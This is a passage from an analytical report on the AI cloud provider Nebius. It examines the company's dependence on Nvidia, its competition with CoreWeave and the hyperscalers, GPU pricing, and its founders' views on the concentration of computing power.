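Nebius still depends on Nvidia. Oninvest observed in 2025 that Nvidia had become a shareholder in a company whose business model depends on access to Nvidia's latest chips. The March agreement extends that dependence from GPUs to central processors, storage, monitoring and inference software. Nebius does a good deal of its own engineering, including building its server racks and cloud platform, but most of its capital spending still goes on technology it doesn't make.

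Korolenko sees Nebius's closeness to Nvidia as an advantage. In May he called Nvidia "our most important hardware supplier at the moment" and said that access to GPUs gives a cloud an edge while they are scarce. He also said that the partnership keeps Nebius's plans aligned with Nvidia's product cycle, which he considers critical for price and performance. Following that cycle makes sense while customers want the newest Nvidia chips, but it also means that Nvidia's release schedule affects how quickly Nebius's existing GPUs lose value.

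Nebius's building plans leave less room for other suppliers than "at the moment" suggests. In August Korolenko expected nearly all of the company's five gigawatts of contracted power to come into service within three to three and a half years, or by early 2030. To reach its goal with Nvidia, Nebius would have to fill all those sites with Nvidia systems or secure more power. It could still buy other chips for additional sites, or offer its software on partners' hardware under the asset-light model.

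The nearer-term risk is to the second Meta contract, whose dedicated capacity is due from early 2027 on Vera Rubin chips. Korolenko's schedule for installing the first of them leaves little room for delay. If Nvidia delivered late, it would hold up one of Nebius's largest contracts, because Nebius could not simply fill the order with another company's chips. Nvidia would have this effect as a supplier, without using the votes from its stake of less than a tenth of the company.

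## Competition among AI clouds and the concentration of computing power

Volozh gave his fullest account of the competition in January 2025, when he estimated for The Innovator who was using the world's AI chips. He said the big model developers (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta) used about half to build and run their own models. Three or four hyperscalers, such as Amazon and Oracle, made another 10% to 20% available to the public. The remaining 30% to 40% went to alternative providers. He said there were dozens of these, but only a few had the technology and capital to sell tens of thousands of GPUs on the open market. He counted Nebius among the largest and named four others: CoreWeave, Lambda, Together and Deep Infra. "Competition is always good," he said, adding that nobody could build fast enough.

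### Checking Volozh's estimate

Volozh gave no source for these shares. They also describe who uses the chips rather than who owns them. When Microsoft rents a GPU from CoreWeave, for example, either company could count it.

Roman Chernin, a Nebius co-founder, said in June 2026 that each hyperscaler's capital spending programme was eight to ten times as large as Nebius's, which then stood at $20 billion to $25 billion for 2026. Even at eight times, three hyperscalers would together spend roughly $480 billion to $600 billion a year. Chernin was speaking to the podcaster Harry Stebbings in an interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, *Nebius Co-Founder on AI Infrastructure Bubbles*.

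CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), and Nebius about $27 billion. Together that is 10% to 12% of what the five companies spend. For independent clouds to reach 30%, the bottom of Volozh's range, the smaller ones would have to spend at least another $140 billion, more than twice the combined budgets of CoreWeave and Nebius. This calculation leaves out Meta, which builds on a similar scale to the hyperscalers.

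This comparison suggests that independent clouds are now adding well under 30% of new capacity. It can't show that Volozh was wrong in January 2025, because it covers a later year and hyperscalers spend some of the money on things other than AI chips.

### Rivals and new entrants

In August 2026, an analyst asked Volozh what it meant for Nebius that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had begun selling computing power at premium prices. He replied that Nebius already shared a market with the three big hyperscaler clouds. He expected that market to grow from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to perhaps a trillion, with room for independent companies alongside the existing giants. He said new sellers "validate the market" but do not change it for Nebius. Singh reports in *Nebius powers past estimates as customers race to secure AI computing power* that Volozh also said demand far exceeded supply.

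That answer is reasonable during a shortage, when one more seller takes few customers from the others. It would be less reassuring if supply caught up with demand, because Nebius would then have to compete on price with companies that have far more money.

Volozh's figures show that Nebius is small in this market. He wants to build a gigawatt of capacity a year and said the market is growing by "tens of gigawatts". Nebius would supply 5% of the new capacity if the market grew by 20 gigawatts a year, and 2.5% if it grew by 40. Earlier on the same call, he described Nebius as one of a few companies in the world able to build more than a gigawatt a year. Both descriptions can be true, since few companies build on that scale and the hyperscalers build many times more.

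Part of his answer is hard to reconcile with his statement in March that building for hyperscalers was a real but temporary business. According to the August transcript, he said that hyperscalers could not build everything and that somebody had to help them, then added, "And that's not us." He broke off, started again and said that Nebius would build the rest of the market.

Stock Alarm has the same words, and the machine translation in Zhitong Finance's *Nebius (NBIS.US) Q2 Conference Call* has the same meaning. But all the versions appear to come from a single transcript, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mishearing. The remark would be false if taken literally, because Nebius is building for Microsoft and Meta. He more likely meant that Nebius's main job is to serve everyone else, which he has been saying since 2025.

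### Nebius and CoreWeave

Volozh says very little about CoreWeave. He included it in his January 2025 list without comment and did not name it on the August 2026 call, although CoreWeave had published its own results the day before. When Stebbings asked Chernin what set Nebius apart from CoreWeave, he replied, "I don't like comparing ourselves with others," but then pointed to the range of work Nebius does itself, from racks and servers to enterprise software. He said this gave Nebius a more diverse customer base.

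The latest results show two companies of very different size:

| | Nebius | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $981 million | $3.66 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 571% | 168% |
| Interest cost in the quarter | $112.5 million | $846 million |
| Net loss in the quarter | $37.5 million | $709 million |
| Revenue forecast for 2026 | low end of $3–3.4 billion | $13–13.3 billion |
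| Capital spending planned for 2026 | about $27 billion | $37–39 billion |
| Signed contracts not yet delivered | more than $40 billion (August) | about $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave is nearly four times as large as Nebius by revenue, and it is still winning more business. Its backlog stood at $104 billion in August, according to Fortune (2026), up more than $28 billion in a quarter. Nebius signed contracts worth more than $12 billion between the start of July and its November results.

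CoreWeave has financed its growth with debt. Interest was 23% of its revenue in the third quarter, compared with about 11% at Nebius. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, quotes an analyst who called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". Because the company has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, it will have to secure any new borrowing against assets such as GPUs or customer contracts.

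Nebius looks safer on these figures, but its capital spending for 2026 is about nine times its expected revenue, compared with about three times for CoreWeave. Nebius also plans to borrow heavily in 2027, so interest is likely to take a larger share of its revenue unless the new capacity opens on time.

Nebius and CoreWeave lack the hyperscalers' main financial advantage. Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta pay for data centres with cash from their businesses, while neoclouds have to use outside money. In the third quarter, CoreWeave received $2.1 billion in advance from customers, more than its operating cash flow. Nebius also relies on prepayments.

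Nvidia, which owns part of both companies, may make outside funding easier to get. Fortune reports that in August Nvidia announced a plan with four large investment firms to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure.

### Software and customers

*Nebius*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, is the most detailed outside comparison of Nebius and CoreWeave. They described Nebius as CoreWeave's most direct competitor and gave it a Gold rating, for strong performance with minor gaps. They wrote after the Microsoft contract of September 2025, and some of their financial points are out of date, including the statement that Nebius had no debt.

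CoreWeave and Nebius differ technically mainly in how they provide GPUs to customers. CoreWeave mostly rents out bare-metal servers on long reservations. Nebius usually runs customers' work inside virtual machines, which are software versions of computers that it can create and remove quickly. This suits customers whose needs rise and fall, such as researchers running experiments or companies serving a model to the public. Customers can also pay less for machines that Nebius may take back at short notice.

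Virtual machines often run more slowly than plain hardware. Nebius told the reviewers that its own do not, because the customer's software has direct access to the GPUs and the fast network linking them. The reviewers' first tests seemed to support this.

Nanos and colleagues were less satisfied with how Nebius reports reliability. Nebius had publicised a 3,000-GPU cluster that ran for 56.6 hours without interruption, an example they considered cherry-picked. They found another Nebius example more believable, in which a cluster of 1,024 GPUs had 13 failures in 14 days, or just under one a day. That was about twice the failure rate per GPU that Meta had reported for a much larger cluster. However, customers of some other well-rated providers had told them of five or more failures a day on clusters of 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs.

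The review supports Volozh's claim that Nebius sells more than hardware, but it does not settle Chernin's claim that Nebius has the broader customer base. Microsoft and Meta's fixed commitments average about half of the revenue Nebius forecasts for 2027. Chernin also told Stebbings that most of Nebius's business was with companies built around AI, so even its smaller customers tend to depend on the same industry. Jacob Bourne, an Emarketer analyst quoted by Singh, agreed that demand was soaring but asked how "diversified and durable" it would be beyond that industry.

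### Does Nebius spread computing power more widely?

Volozh says that Nebius can choose its customers, which lets it serve independent AI developers and support a competitive market. Yet in March 2026 about half its capacity served the giant customers. In January 2025 Volozh counted chips by who used them. Under that method, Microsoft's and Meta's share of Nebius's capacity counts toward the big model developers, even though Nebius owns the machines.

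Nebius therefore adds less capacity for customers other than the giants than its building plans suggest. If it supplies 5% of new capacity and half of that goes to the giants, it adds 2.5% for everyone else. While GPUs are scarce, another company would probably have bought the chips if Nebius had not, so Nebius can mainly change who gets to use them.

The four large core cloud deals of mid-2026 count in its favour on that point, because two of the buyers are AI developers outside the giants. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's head of sales, said that all four customers already had a supplier, in some cases a hyperscaler. Constellation Research took this to mean that Nebius had displaced its rivals. Boroditsky claimed less, saying that the customers wanted a partner with which to expand. They may well have kept their old suppliers, but they would still be less dependent on any one company.

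The giant contracts could also widen access indirectly if they pay for capacity that Nebius later rents to others, but the company's published revenue figures don't show how much this has happened.

### Higher prices and smaller builders

Independent capacity helps small developers only if they can afford it. When Nebius auctioned Blackwell capacity in mid-2026, the winning bid was 15% above the company's previous record price and 20% above the prices it expected from deals under negotiation. Boroditsky said Nebius held the auction to find out what the capacity was worth at a time when it had several buyers for every GPU. Nebius auctioned only a small part of its capacity, but he expected the result to influence its prices and negotiations more broadly.

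Short contracts cost even more. Volozh said Nebius was negotiating deals of up to six months at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt, and sometimes more, about twice the rate in its core contracts. If both are yearly rates, six months of capacity costs about as much as a full year on a core contract. A developer that needs a large cluster for one training run may still prefer a short contract because it avoids paying for later years. But the buyers Boroditsky described, unlike most small startups, want large clusters of Nvidia's GB300 chips for three to six months, often just before releasing a model.

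The terms favour customers with cash in other ways. About 70% of the deals Nebius closed in the second quarter included an upfront payment. Boroditsky said that Nebius looks after existing customers before new ones, then considers price, prepayment and contract length, in that order. A young company that can't pay much or commit for long is badly placed to get a large cluster.

Zhitong Finance concluded that bargaining power was moving towards sellers such as Nebius. Prices have risen even though Nebius, CoreWeave, xAI and the hyperscalers all sell computing power, because demand has grown faster than their combined supply. The shortage might be worse without the independent clouds, but they have not ended it.

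Chernin told Stebbings that a customer's real cost depends on how reliably the machines run and how many tokens it gets out of them, so the price of a GPU is the wrong thing to look at. Token Factory, the Nebius service that charges by the token, can make a model cheaper to run by shrinking it or by reusing earlier calculations. Stebbings put the possible saving at up to 70%, which would far outweigh a 15% rise in GPU prices.

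This route is open to many more customers. Chernin estimates that only about a dozen companies in the world can use bare metal on the largest scale, while hundreds can use managed GPUs and thousands can buy tokens. He gave the example of the financial company Revolut, which at first spent about 99% of its budget for running models on closed ones, mainly OpenAI's. Some of its planned uses were too expensive with closed models, so it began moving to open ones.

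Small companies that build products on existing models can benefit from Nebius even while GPU prices rise. Those that want to train their own large models gain much less, because they need the clusters that Nebius is selling to the highest bidders. Chernin accepted that prices have a limit for both groups. Nebius had raised prices a couple of months before the interview and still could not meet demand, but he said that at some price customers' own products would stop making money.

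### Why concentration matters to Volozh and Chernin

The Innovator gave Volozh an opening to discuss political power when it asked about the global AI race and noted that governments had begun to treat AI computing power as a strategic resource. He replied with his breakdown of the market and said that Nebius gave customers "freedom of choice". He mentioned the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, only to explain why the big developers used so many chips.

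His reasons were also commercial in August 2026, when he spoke of independent developers, room for new companies and a competitive market. He did not argue on either occasion that concentration threatened safety or gave a few companies too much political power. An earnings call is an unlikely place for such an argument, and he may hold views that he did not express there. His remarks amount to a case for more suppliers and more choice, and he did not object to the giants' size as such.

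When Stebbings asked Chernin to name the biggest threat to Nebius other than competition, he answered, "Consolidation, in general." If three to five "super-companies" or "super-empires" controlled everything, he said, they would need companies like Nebius only for physical infrastructure. Nebius would be left with the bare-metal business that Volozh calls temporary, and would have little use for the software it has built for other customers.

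He also gave a reason beyond business, saying that a diverse world was better "for us as humans, too". On the August call he said that even society benefits from competition. Chernin told Stebbings that the major parts of the world should each have access to capable models, and that Europe needed more companies building models and products to create demand for data centres. These remarks are closer to an argument about power than anything Volozh said in The Innovator or on the August call, but Chernin did not explain how concentration would harm the public.

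Stebbings objected that value was already concentrating in fewer and fewer companies. Chernin said he hoped this would not continue, because so many people want to build things independently. But wanting to build does little to prevent concentration if people can't get the chips, and the cloud business favours large companies. Chernin said as much about Nebius: "If you're not large enough, nobody needs you to exist." If he is right, even the independent part of the market will end up with a few large companies.
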